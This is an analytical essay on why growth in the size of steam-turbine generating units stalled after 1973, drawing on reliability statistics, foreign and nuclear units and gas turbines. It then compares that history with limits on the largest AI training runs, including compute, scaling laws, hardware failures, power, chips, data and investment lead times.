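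Paul Joskow's *Productivity Growth and Technical Change in the Generation of Electricity* (1987) supports Gordon's view that the industry had stopped improving. Joskow concluded that productivity growth and technical change had "virtually ceased in the past decade", and that some estimates showed a decline. That decade began in the late 1970s, so his conclusion does not help determine when progress stopped.

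### Could makers fix the faults?

Large units became more reliable, which suggests that they had not reached a physical limit. Gordon reports that Westinghouse equipment shipped in 1965–69 had a forced outage rate of 9% after its first year of service. The rate fell to 2% for 1975–80 shipments and 0.5% for 1980–84 shipments. For a machine that runs 7,000 hours a year, this is a drop from about 690 hours of breakdowns a year to 35.

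An improvement of that size could have changed the economics of large units. From 1964 to 1973, units over 600 MW lost about 480 hours a year to turbine and generator failures. Reducing that to 35 hours would have raised their availability from 72.9% to about 78%. If 300 MW units had not improved as well, the break-even exponent for an 800 MW unit would have risen from 0.83 to 0.90. That is the top of the range most studies found, so the larger unit would almost always have been at least as cheap per available kilowatt.

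This calculation favors large units, because small ones probably improved too. Gordon doesn't give the sizes of the Westinghouse machines, and the later ones may have had less ambitious designs. Makers also had fewer orders by then and more time to learn from each machine, which is what critics of design by extrapolation had wanted. The figures also exclude boilers, which caused more outages than turbines and generators combined.

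Boilers could also be fixed, but the fixes cost money. When Homer City's owners bought two 600 MW supercritical units in 1969, they specified little beyond basic conditions and emphasized low cost. For a 650 MW subcritical unit in 1977, they asked for tube walls a third thicker and a maximum gas speed about a third lower. Ash erosion rises roughly with the cube of gas speed, so the slower gas alone would have cut wear by almost three-quarters. At Cumberland, James Agnew gradually modified what he called the "prototype units", partly by changing the furnaces and adding boiler surface, and then reduced the staff.

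The labor savings from building larger plants also shrank and then recovered, which would not have happened if there had been a permanent limit on size. Gordon estimates that doubling a coal plant's capacity required 45% more workers in 1948, 64% more in 1968 and 40% more in 1987.

### Efficiency, availability and the missing orders

Technological stasis best explains why thermal efficiency stopped improving. Average efficiency leveled off around 1960, when demand was strong and utilities had not yet bought most of their troublesome large units. That was too early for either hasty design or the 1970s economy to explain it.

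Hasty design explains much of the poor availability of large units, since makers later corrected many of the faults, but some of it came from having more components that could fail. Reliability improved while size and efficiency stood still, so "stasis" describes it poorly. The 1970s economy could not have caused breakdowns that utilities were already recording in the 1960s, though tight budgets may have delayed some repairs.

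Orders for larger units ended in at least two phases. After ordering Cumberland, probably around 1968, utilities had about five years of strong demand in which they could have ordered something bigger. Trouble with units already in service and the availability of nuclear power are both plausible reasons that they did not. Wise reports that reactor orders rose from three in 1962 to 38 in 1972, so many utilities that wanted more than 1,000 MW from one unit could get it from a reactor. The pause before 1973 also does not prove that growth had ended, because Ravenswood 3 had held the size record for about five years before Paradise 3 overtook it.

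After 1973, weak demand and high borrowing costs would have stopped growth in unit size even if larger machines had worked perfectly. By the time Westinghouse had cut its failure rate to 0.5%, few utilities needed new units of any size, and in 1987 utilities opened no new fossil-fueled steam plants.

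## Have larger and more efficient units been built since?

American utilities kept building 1,300 MW coal units until 1991, but never built a larger one. Builders abroad have since made larger units, but only 4% larger for coal and about a third larger for nuclear power. It was therefore physically possible to exceed the 1973 record, but unit size has grown very slowly since then, even in countries with strong demand.

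### The last 1,300 MW coal units

Six more units of this size followed Cumberland and Amos. AEP added Gavin 1 and 2 in 1974 and 1975, Mountaineer in 1980, and Rockport 1 and 2 in 1984 and 1989. The last, Zimmer in Ohio, started up in 1991 after its owners converted a nearly finished nuclear plant to coal. Modern Power Systems reports that Mountaineer, Rockport and Zimmer had 31-inch last-stage blades, one inch longer than those at Cumberland and Amos. Because the design changed so little, makers and owners could correct faults in one machine before they started the next.

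The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid and collects outage records from utilities. AmerenUE's *Data Information Request* (2000), a filing with Missouri's utility regulator, includes NERC's averages for coal units in 1994–98.

| Unit size (MW) | Availability | Forced outage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 87.8% | 3.9% |
| 200–299 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
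| 300–399 | 84.1% | 6.2% |
| 400–599 | 84.3% | 5.5% |
| 600–799 | 87.0% | 4.6% |
| 800–999 | 87.2% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 and over | 83.3% | 6.1% |

In 1964–73, units of 600 MW and over had an availability of only 72.9% and a forced outage rate of 16.5%. By the 1990s, units of 600 to 999 MW were slightly more reliable than those of 200–299 MW. The earlier figures cover all fossil fuels and leave out publicly owned utilities, so the two sets aren't exactly comparable, but that could hardly account for a change this large.

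Availability for the largest units was still about three percentage points lower than for the 200–299 MW class and four lower than for the 800–999 MW class. The group had only 13 units, so one or two poor performers could have noticeably lowered its average. The nine 1,300 MW units probably made up most of the group.

With these figures, a 1,300 MW unit would now cost less per available kilowatt than a 250 MW unit at any scale exponent below 0.98, which includes nearly every published estimate. It would cost less than a 900 MW unit only if the exponent were below 0.88. At Ling's exponent of 0.854, it would be only 1% cheaper than the 900 MW unit, before counting the cost of extra reserves. So even after makers had fixed most of the faults, a utility that could buy a 900 MW unit had little reason to buy a 1,300 MW one.

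The two 900 MW coal units at the Intermountain plant in Utah show that large units could be reliable. Intermountain Power Agency's *Operational Statistics Summary* (2018) and the 2021 edition put the plant's equivalent availability at 90 to 95% and its forced outage rate at no more than 1.3% in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2021. But its efficiency was unremarkable, and fell from 35.7% in 2015 to 32.9% in 2020 as its capacity factor dropped from 78% to 43%.

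### Has the size penalty disappeared?

The newest averages by size use a slightly different measure, which estimates how often a unit is fully or partly broken down when the grid needs it. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, publishes NERC's five-year averages for coal units.

| Unit size (MW) | 2002–06 | 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| 200–299 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 300–399 | 6.2% | 14.0% |
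| 600–799 | 6.6% | 11.1% |

In both periods, units of 600–799 MW did only one or two points worse than units of 200–299 MW. In the second period, units of 300–399 MW did worst.

PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, also reports on units of 800 MW and over. Their average outage rate was lower than that of 200–799 MW units in 2014–18 (10.7% versus 11.7%), higher in 2018–22 (18.6% versus 13.1%), and lower again in 2020–24 (12.2% versus 15.2%). The largest class had only 17 to 21 units, so a few long breakdowns could reverse the ranking. The figures cover all fossil steam units and do not show consistently higher outage rates for larger ones.

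However, coal units of every size have become less reliable. Their overall forced outage rate rose from 11.2% in 2024 to 14.1% in 2025, according to Montalbano's *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*. NERC also surveyed owners whose outages had risen sharply. Of the 26 units in the responses, 16 had equipment damage that significantly prolonged their outages.

Utility Dive quotes NERC's explanation that most large coal units are over 40 years old and were not designed for regular cycling. Cycling may matter more than age. NERC's *2007-2011 Historical Availability Statistics* (2012) gives the availability of 400–599 MW coal units as 84.8%, slightly higher than in 1994–98, although the average unit was by then more than 30 years old. Reliability worsened later, as coal plants ran less. The capacity factor of the 600–799 MW class fell from 76% in 2002–06 to 48% in 2020–24.

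A large plant can still cause trouble when it fails at a bad moment. During the Arctic storm of December 2022, TVA had about 8,000 MW of coal and gas capacity offline at the worst point, according to IEEFA's *Fossil Fuels Fail Reliability Test*. The Cumberland plant accounted for 2,470 MW of that, nearly a third.

### Larger coal units abroad

The Soviet Union came closest to the American record in the 1970s. *Soviet Energy Technologies* describes the standard Soviet units as 300, 500 and, most recently, 800 MW. At the end of 1974, units of 500 MW and over made up only 0.8% of Soviet fossil-fired steam capacity, compared with 27.5% in the United States. The 1,200 MW unit at Kostroma followed in 1979. It could sustain 1,380 MW, slightly more than Cumberland's rating, but it remained the only one of its kind.

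Relative to generating equipment, fuel was also roughly 3.6 times as expensive in the Soviet Union as in the United States in 1970, which made high-pressure steam a better investment. Soviet planners kept very little reserve capacity. In the Center region in 1970, peak demand equaled 98% of installed capacity, and operators often cut customers off at peak times. Planners could therefore choose a large unit without paying for spare capacity to cover its failure. Engineers could evidently build such units, but the Soviet examples are poor evidence that they were economical.

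Japan and Germany settled at about 1,000 MW. The Japanese unit Tachibana-wan 2, which entered service in December 2000, is rated at 1,050 MW. Germany's lignite-fired Niederaussem K followed in 2002 at 1,012 MW. Two slightly smaller German lignite units, Lippendorf and Boxberg Q, reached net efficiencies of 42.4% and 42.7% by the European convention.

China is the best test of whether weak demand kept units from growing, because its electricity use rose by more than 10% a year in the 2000s. Its first 1,000 MW units started up at Yuhuan in 2006, and utilities have since built more than a hundred of about that size. But only one coal unit, the 1,350 MW unit at Pingshan, has clearly exceeded the American record. It started up at the end of 2020, and its reported design efficiency is about 49% by the European convention, or perhaps 45 to 47% by the American one.

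If weak demand had been the only obstacle, Chinese utilities should have moved past 1,300 MW quickly. They didn't, which fits the flat cost curve better. But Chinese makers relied heavily on licensed foreign designs, so they may have stayed at 1,000 MW partly because that was the size European and Japanese firms offered.

### Better steels and simpler turbines

From the 1980s, makers had ferritic steels with 9 to 12% chromium that were strong enough for thick pipes and rotors at around 1,100°F, so these parts no longer needed the austenitic steel that had cracked at Eddystone. But the 12% chromium steel used for rotors is hard enough to wear the bearings, so makers weld a softer steel onto the parts of the shaft that turn in them.

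Tachibana-wan 2 takes steam at 1,112°F and reheats it to 1,130°F. Eddystone ran at roughly that temperature for most of its life, so a record-setting temperature took 40 years to become an ordinary commercial choice. The method used earlier for Eddystone gives an efficiency gain of less than one percentage point for the increase from 1,000°F.

Better blades raised efficiency by about as much. Computer models of steam flow let designers shape each blade more precisely, and the best high- and intermediate-pressure sections now reach efficiencies of 94% and 96%. McNerney and colleagues' list of losses assumed 92% for a whole turbine. Raising that to 95% would add about one point to the efficiency of an average plant. Higher pressure, a second reheat and cold cooling water explain much of the rest of the difference between the best modern units and the American average. The European convention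 also makes the difference look bigger than it is.

Computer models also helped with vibration. In many modern designs, the blades have interlocking pieces at the tip and halfway along. These press together as the rotor spins and join the row into a continuous ring, which vibrates dangerously at fewer frequencies.

Makers mostly used longer blades to build turbines of the same size with fewer parts, though they could have built much larger ones. Hirono 5, a 600 MW Japanese unit from 2004, has only two casings, because its 48-inch steel blades provide enough exhaust area with one low-pressure casing. Siemens designed a 1,000 MW turbine for Yuhuan with two low-pressure casings, where Niederaussem K had needed three. Some five-casing machines also share bearings between neighboring casings, so they have six bearings instead of ten.

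Shorter machines, with fewer casings, also expand less as they warm up. A five-casing turbine can grow by up to 55 millimeters, more than two inches, so its bearing supports have to slide along the foundation. If they stick, the casings can distort and the shaft can vibrate. Having fewer casings also means there are fewer parts whose failure can stop the unit.

### How much larger are nuclear turbines?

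The largest steam turbines are now in nuclear plants. They run at half speed, or 1,500 rpm on a 50-hertz grid. Taishan 1 in China entered commercial service in December 2018 with a gross output of 1,750 MW. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, with a turbine of about 1,720 MW, began regular production in April 2023. The turbines for Hinkley Point C in Britain, still under construction, are rated at 1,770 MW each. Sizewell C, which the British government gave final approval in July 2025, copies the Hinkley design, so its units will be no larger.

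Even 1,770 MW is only 1.36 times the 1973 record. From Cumberland to Taishan, the record grew by about 0.7% a year, compared with 7.8% a year in the 25 years of rapid growth. At the earlier rate, the record would have risen from 1,300 to 1,770 MW in about four years and reached about 38,000 MW by 2018.

The nuclear ratings also overstate how far turbines have advanced. The table applies Horseman's speed-squared rule to several single-shaft turbines and, for comparison, to one of Cumberland's two shafts.

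| Unit | In service | Output per shaft (MW) | Speed (rpm) | Equivalent output at 3,600 rpm (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumberland, one shaft | 1973 | about 650 | 3,600 | 650 |
| Kostroma 9 | 1979 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 833 |
| Chooz B and Civaux (nuclear) | late 1990s | 1,550 | 1,500 | 269 |
| Hekinan 4 and 5 | early 2000s | 1,000 | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| Niederaussem K | 2002 | 1,012 | 3,000 | 703 |
| Taishan 1 (nuclear) | 2018 | 1,750 | 1,500 | 304 |

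By this measure, the most advanced machines are the 1,000 MW turbines at Hekinan in Japan, which produce about 1.5 times as much power as one Cumberland shaft at the same speed. The nuclear turbines reached their size mainly by turning slowly, although the measure understates how advanced they are, because reactors supply cooler, wetter steam and a turbine needs much more of it for each megawatt.

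No 2,000 MW unit has entered service, although Modern Power Systems judged around 2007 that a nuclear turbine of that size was technically feasible, with steel blades about six feet long. Its low-pressure rotors would have bodies about ten feet across, welded from billets of up to 45 metric tons, which would be difficult to make and to move by rail. The magazine also thought coal turbines of 1,700 to 1,800 MW were possible on 50-hertz grids. It expected both types to cost more per kilowatt than smaller machines at first but to become economical once established, as had happened before.

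The grid can also limit unit size. Finland's grid operator could not let the sudden loss of a unit exceed 1,300 MW, which is less than Olkiluoto 3 produces. It therefore arranged for industrial customers to lose about 300 MW of supply automatically whenever the unit trips.

### Gas turbines instead of bigger steam units

In the United States, utilities and independent power companies got most of their new fuel-burning capacity from gas turbines. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expands the hot gas through rows of blades. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then raises steam for a separate steam turbine. The overall efficiency is

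gas turbine efficiency + (1 − gas turbine efficiency) × share of the remaining heat that the steam turbine converts

If the gas turbine converts 38% of the fuel's energy and the steam turbine converts 32% of what remains, the plant converts 58% overall. The best plants now exceed 60% by the European convention, or roughly 55% by the American one.

Combined-cycle plants got around the metal limits that had stopped steam plants. A superheater tube has to be at least as hot as the steam inside it, because the heat passes through its wall. Gas turbine blades can stay hundreds of degrees cooler than the gas around them, because air flows through channels inside the blades. The gas can therefore enter the turbine at more than 2,500°F, far above any practical steam temperature.

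Ordinary plants are less efficient than the best ones. PJM (2018) used typical heat rates of 7,500 Btu per kWh for combined-cycle plants (45% efficiency), 10,000 for steam plants (34%) and 15,000 for gas turbines on their own (23%). With gas at $5 per million Btu, the fuel for one megawatt-hour costs $37.50, $50 and $75 respectively. A utility could gain 11 percentage points of efficiency by switching from steam to combined-cycle plants, many times what hotter steam would have given it.

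The Fuel Use Act of 1978 delayed the change by restricting the use of gas in new power plants until Congress lifted the restrictions in 1987. Some utilities later returned to supercritical coal units, beginning with an 870 MW unit at Council Bluffs, Iowa, but the last large American coal plant entered service in 2013.

Gas turbines also removed much of the reason to build large units. A factory can make the same model many times and ship it nearly complete, so a buyer benefits from the savings of repeated production without ordering a record-sized machine. A combined-cycle plant takes two or three years to build, while a large coal unit took five or more, and the shorter schedule reduces interest charges and forecasting errors. Construction is also a smaller share of the cost of gas-fired power, and fuel a larger one, so a given saving on construction matters less.

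Smaller blocks also need less reserve. The consulting firm Brattle (2026) describes the representative combined-cycle plant in PJM's region as 750 MW, with two gas turbines and one steam turbine, the same as in its 2022 review. If one gas turbine fails, the plant can keep running at about half power. Losing the other half uses 25% of the reserve on the example system with 1,500 MW to spare, compared with 87% for losing a 1,300 MW unit. Combined-cycle plants also break down less often. In PJM, their outage rate in 2020–24 was 3.9%, compared with 15.1% for fossil steam units.

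By 2026, combined-cycle plants made up 29% of PJM's capacity and coal plants 17%. The three machines in Brattle's representative plant normally have similar ratings, so its steam turbine produces about 250 MW, only slightly more than State Line 1 did in 1929.

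## Do the largest AI training runs show similar limits?

The largest AI training runs have grown far faster than turbines did. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of four to six. At the turbine boom's 7.8% a year, a fivefold increase took more than 21 years.

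### How large are the biggest runs?

As of September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Like most such figures, this is an outside estimate, because AI companies rarely publish their training compute. In 2025 the news site Transformer doubted suggestions that xAI had reached 10²⁷ FLOP and mentioned other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

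Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The record therefore rose 25-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or about fourfold a year. At that pace it would have reached 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, seven times the figure for Grok 4, but no run of that size is publicly known.

The known record has thus stood for 17 months, although an unannounced run may have beaten it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Anthropic credits better algorithms. Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Vladimir Nesov considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for that model, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. He also guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January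 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would fit what Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer in 2025, when he forecast that nobody would start a new 10²⁷ FLOP run until 2027.

The hardware for a larger run already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically achieves 30 to 40% of that. If the whole site spent 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on one run at 30%, it would perform

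700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million = 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

or 3.6 times Grok 4's total. By November 2026 a still larger site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had overtaken New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### What does ten times more compute buy?

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of a run, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers score these predictions. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. This average is called the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.90), or 41%.

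Researchers have found that loss falls with compute roughly according to a scaling law:

loss = floor + b × compute^(−α)

No model can get its loss below the floor, because text is partly unpredictable. The equation has the same form as Phung's equation for the cost of a power plant, a constant plus a power of size. Suppose the floor is 1.70, the loss starts 0.25 above it, and α is 0.15, which is close to what DeepMind's researchers found in 2022. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the remaining gap between the loss and the floor by 29%.

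| Compute | Gap above the floor | Loss | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.250 | 1.950 | – |
| 10× | 0.177 | 1.877 | −3.7% |
| 100× | 0.125 | 1.825 | −2.8% |
| 1,000× | 0.089 | 1.789 | −2.0% |

Each row costs the developer about ten times as much as the one before and lowers the loss by less. But under the scaling law, the loss keeps falling as runs grow, so the law sets no maximum size. The law also doesn't measure how useful a given reduction is, since a slightly lower loss may be enough for a model to solve a new kind of problem.

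GPT-4.5 brought this trade-off to public attention. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Outside estimates put its compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. According to Fortune (2025), its performance did not improve enough across the board to justify a grander name. It was also expensive to run. *GPT-4.5*, an online note about the model, lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

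In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later published the pretraining losses of the company's models, measured on a sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876. That is a 3.7% reduction, the same as in the first step of the example. The exact match is luck, because the text was different and OpenAI's methods had also improved. But despite the disappointment, the larger run seems to have lowered the loss by about as much as a scaling law would predict.

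GPT-4.5 looked poor because there was a cheaper alternative. OpenAI gave its reasoning models, o1 and o3, a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, lists the losses next to scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
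|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. o3 scored 22 points more with almost the same pretraining loss. Radar Digital cautions that the index combines results from different test settings, but the gap is probably too wide for this to reverse the order.

OpenAI responded by using less pretraining compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that apart from GPT-4.5, the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

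After February 2026, pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast as before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the rate of decline rose from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

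It is unclear how much of this came from larger runs, because OpenAI did not publish the compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against FLOP. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute at once. If so, the flat years resemble the early troubles of large turbines, which makers later corrected. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change of slope is a measurement artifact, which is possible because OpenAI tested on only a small amount of held-out text.

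Diminishing returns have therefore made larger runs expensive but not impossible. In 2024 and 2025, they also made larger runs a worse use of money than other ways of improving models.

### Why can one failed processor stop a run?

In a synchronous run, developers split each batch of text among all the processors. Each processor calculates how the parameters should change to fit its share. The processors then exchange and average their results, update the parameters, and begin the next step together. If one processor fails, the others cannot finish the average, so they wait. The cluster is a series system, like a boiler, turbine and generator, but with many thousands of parts.

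Meta published unusually detailed figures for Llama 3.1, which it trained in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every

54 × 24 ÷ 419 = 3.1 hours

Each processor, together with its share of the network and other equipment, caused an interruption only about once in six years. A run with ten times as many equally reliable processors would stop every 19 minutes.

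Developers limit the damage with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state. After a failure, they replace the broken machine with a spare and restart from the last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while rare ones mean repeating more work. With the best interval between them, the share of time lost is roughly

√(2 × time to save ÷ time between failures) + (time to restart ÷ time between failures)

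If saving takes 10 seconds and restarting takes 10 minutes, a cluster that fails every 3.1 hours loses about 10% of its time. Both times are assumptions, but the result is consistent with Meta's report that the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. With a failure every 19 minutes, the same cluster would lose about two-thirds of its time. To bring the loss back to 10%, its operators would have to save and restart ten times faster.

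Some developers have managed something close to this. Google reported in 2025 that hardware failures interrupted its training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. Google's software dropped the affected group of chips and continued on the rest at about 97% of full speed. Each reconfiguration took tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing.

Results from a larger cluster were worse. Meta's engineers wrote in 2026 that on about 100,000 processors, a fully synchronous run would spend only 44% of its time on useful training. They divided the processors into groups that each held a full copy of the model, so that when one group failed the others could continue. This raised the useful share to 80%. The remaining 20% is equivalent to leaving 20,000 processors idle, which is expensive but far from a reason to stop.

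Large turbine units did worse, with an availability of 73%, even though they had far fewer parts. The main difference is in repairs. A utility had to let a turbine cool for days before its crew could open it, and it had no second rotor ready to take over. An AI cluster consists of thousands of interchangeable machines, so its operators can keep a few percent of them as spares and repair broken ones while the run continues. Developers have so far avoided this limit through engineering, though doing so takes more spare hardware and software work as clusters grow.

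### How far away are the physical ceilings?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of several constraints would allow by 2030. The last column compares Epoch AI's ranges with the estimate for Grok 4.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
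| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Taking all of these together, Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. If the record is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026, developers would have to multiply it by about 4.5 each year to reach that size by the end of 2030.

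#### Communication delay

The highest limit on the size of a training run comes from the time each step takes, and it is also the closest to a law of nature. In each step, calculations have to pass through the model's layers in order, forward and then back, and the chips have to exchange their results. Adding chips lets the run process more text in each step but doesn't shorten this sequence. Beyond the critical batch size, extra text per step helps less and less, so a larger run needs more steps. At two seconds a step, a 100-day run has time for 4.3 million steps.

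This limit does rule out a larger computation for a given network and length of run, much as the speed of steam limited how much steam a turbine exhaust could pass. Epoch AI thought better network layouts or faster links could raise the limit, and the largest known run is thousands of times below it.

Developers can also spread a run across several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. This was not easy, and Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, has said that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and systems as GPT-4. Like turbine makers who divided a unit between two shafts, developers can get past the limit on a single site by paying for extra equipment, such as fast links between the sites.

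Longer runs have been another way to get more compute from the same chips. Epoch AI found that the length of leading runs was growing 1.4-fold a year and would reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. It considers runs longer than a year unlikely, because a developer that committed its chips for two years would probably finish behind a rival that started later with better chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from fivefold a year to 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster.

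#### Power

Llama 3.1's 16,000 processors needed about 27 MW, counting cooling and other equipment. A 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected a 24-fold gain in compute per unit of power by 2030, from three sources: chips that were four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic that doubled their output, and runs that lasted three times as long. The power needed is then

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 = 5,600 MW

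which Epoch AI rounded to 6,000 MW, more than four units the size of those at Cumberland.

So far, developers have found power faster than many expected. The New Carlisle site has a capacity of about 1,100 MW, some 40 times the power used to train Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* states in a September 2026 summary that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would pass 6,000 MW in late 2028.

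The efficiency gains look less certain. New Carlisle needs almost 1.6 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, only slightly less than the 1.7 that Epoch AI calculated for an actual H100 in 2024. Other sites may do better with newer chips. But without the expected fourfold improvement, the 2030 run would need more than 22,000 MW, which would probably have to come from several campuses.

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before the other constraints did. The need for more power makes a larger run more expensive and can delay it, but a company willing to pay can build new gas or solar plants within three to five years. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 this power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips it served.

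#### Chips

The chip forecast has also held up. Taiwan's TSMC made between one and two million H100s in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to two million H100s, twice the computing power it had shipped in the previous quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, and it cannot keep growing at that rate unless those runs take an ever larger share of the world's chips.

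#### Data

The compute in a run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Under a common rule of thumb, the best balance is about 20 tokens for each parameter, which gives

compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

A tenfold larger run therefore needs only about three times as much text. By this rule, a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 41 trillion tokens, and the 2030 run about 820 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, including images, audio and video.

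At the low end, developers would have to use all the text twice. Experiments in 2023 suggested that this does little harm, since repeating a data set up to about five times worked nearly as well as using the same amount of new text. But those data sets were far smaller, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Quality is a more serious concern, because scaling laws assume that the additional text is as good as the rest, and developers presumably use their best text first.

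This resembles utilities having to burn worse coal than their boilers were designed for. It may reduce the gains from a larger run long before the text runs out. Reinforcement learning and text written by other models can supply more training material, but nobody has published enough to show how far they can replace human writing in the largest runs.

### Lead times and money

Utilities ordered their largest units about five years before the units began operating. AI projects began with hardly any delay, because developers could rent the computing power they needed. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the lead time from planning a new model to deploying it rises with a company's investment in computing.

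| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

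Each tenfold increase in cost adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI argued that this alone would slow growth, because investors want to see what one model earns before they pay for one ten times as expensive. OpenAI's spending on computing grew 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025. At that rate, its computing equipment would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. It also acknowledged that the effect could be much weaker, since xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

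The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The argument could still be right, because the longest delays affect projects larger than any that companies have finished.

Even before lead times become a constraint, an AI company has competing uses for its chips. According to You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 200,000 of them. In practice, he thought, the company would have had to commit about half its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Weak demand discouraged utilities from buying larger units, whereas strong demand for existing AI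 models helped discourage larger training runs in 2025.

The cost of a single run is still small compared with these investments. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 to show that the most expensive run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute rose 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, so on these estimates the cost per operation fell by about 60%. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, so a 100-day run on the whole site would cost far more, about $2.4 billion if its equipment lasts four years.

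Money becomes a more serious obstacle by 2030. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers projected that if past trends continued, the largest one would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9,000 MW. Investors could fund such a machine, but they would have to commit the money before knowing how much the resulting model could earn. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a data center takes two years to build, its owner is planning for a run 25 times as large as today's. A utility that ordered a record unit in the 1960s was buying a machine only about twice as large as any then running. However, the AI company has a better fallback, because it can use the chips to serve customers if the large run disappoints, while a utility could only repair a bad turbine.

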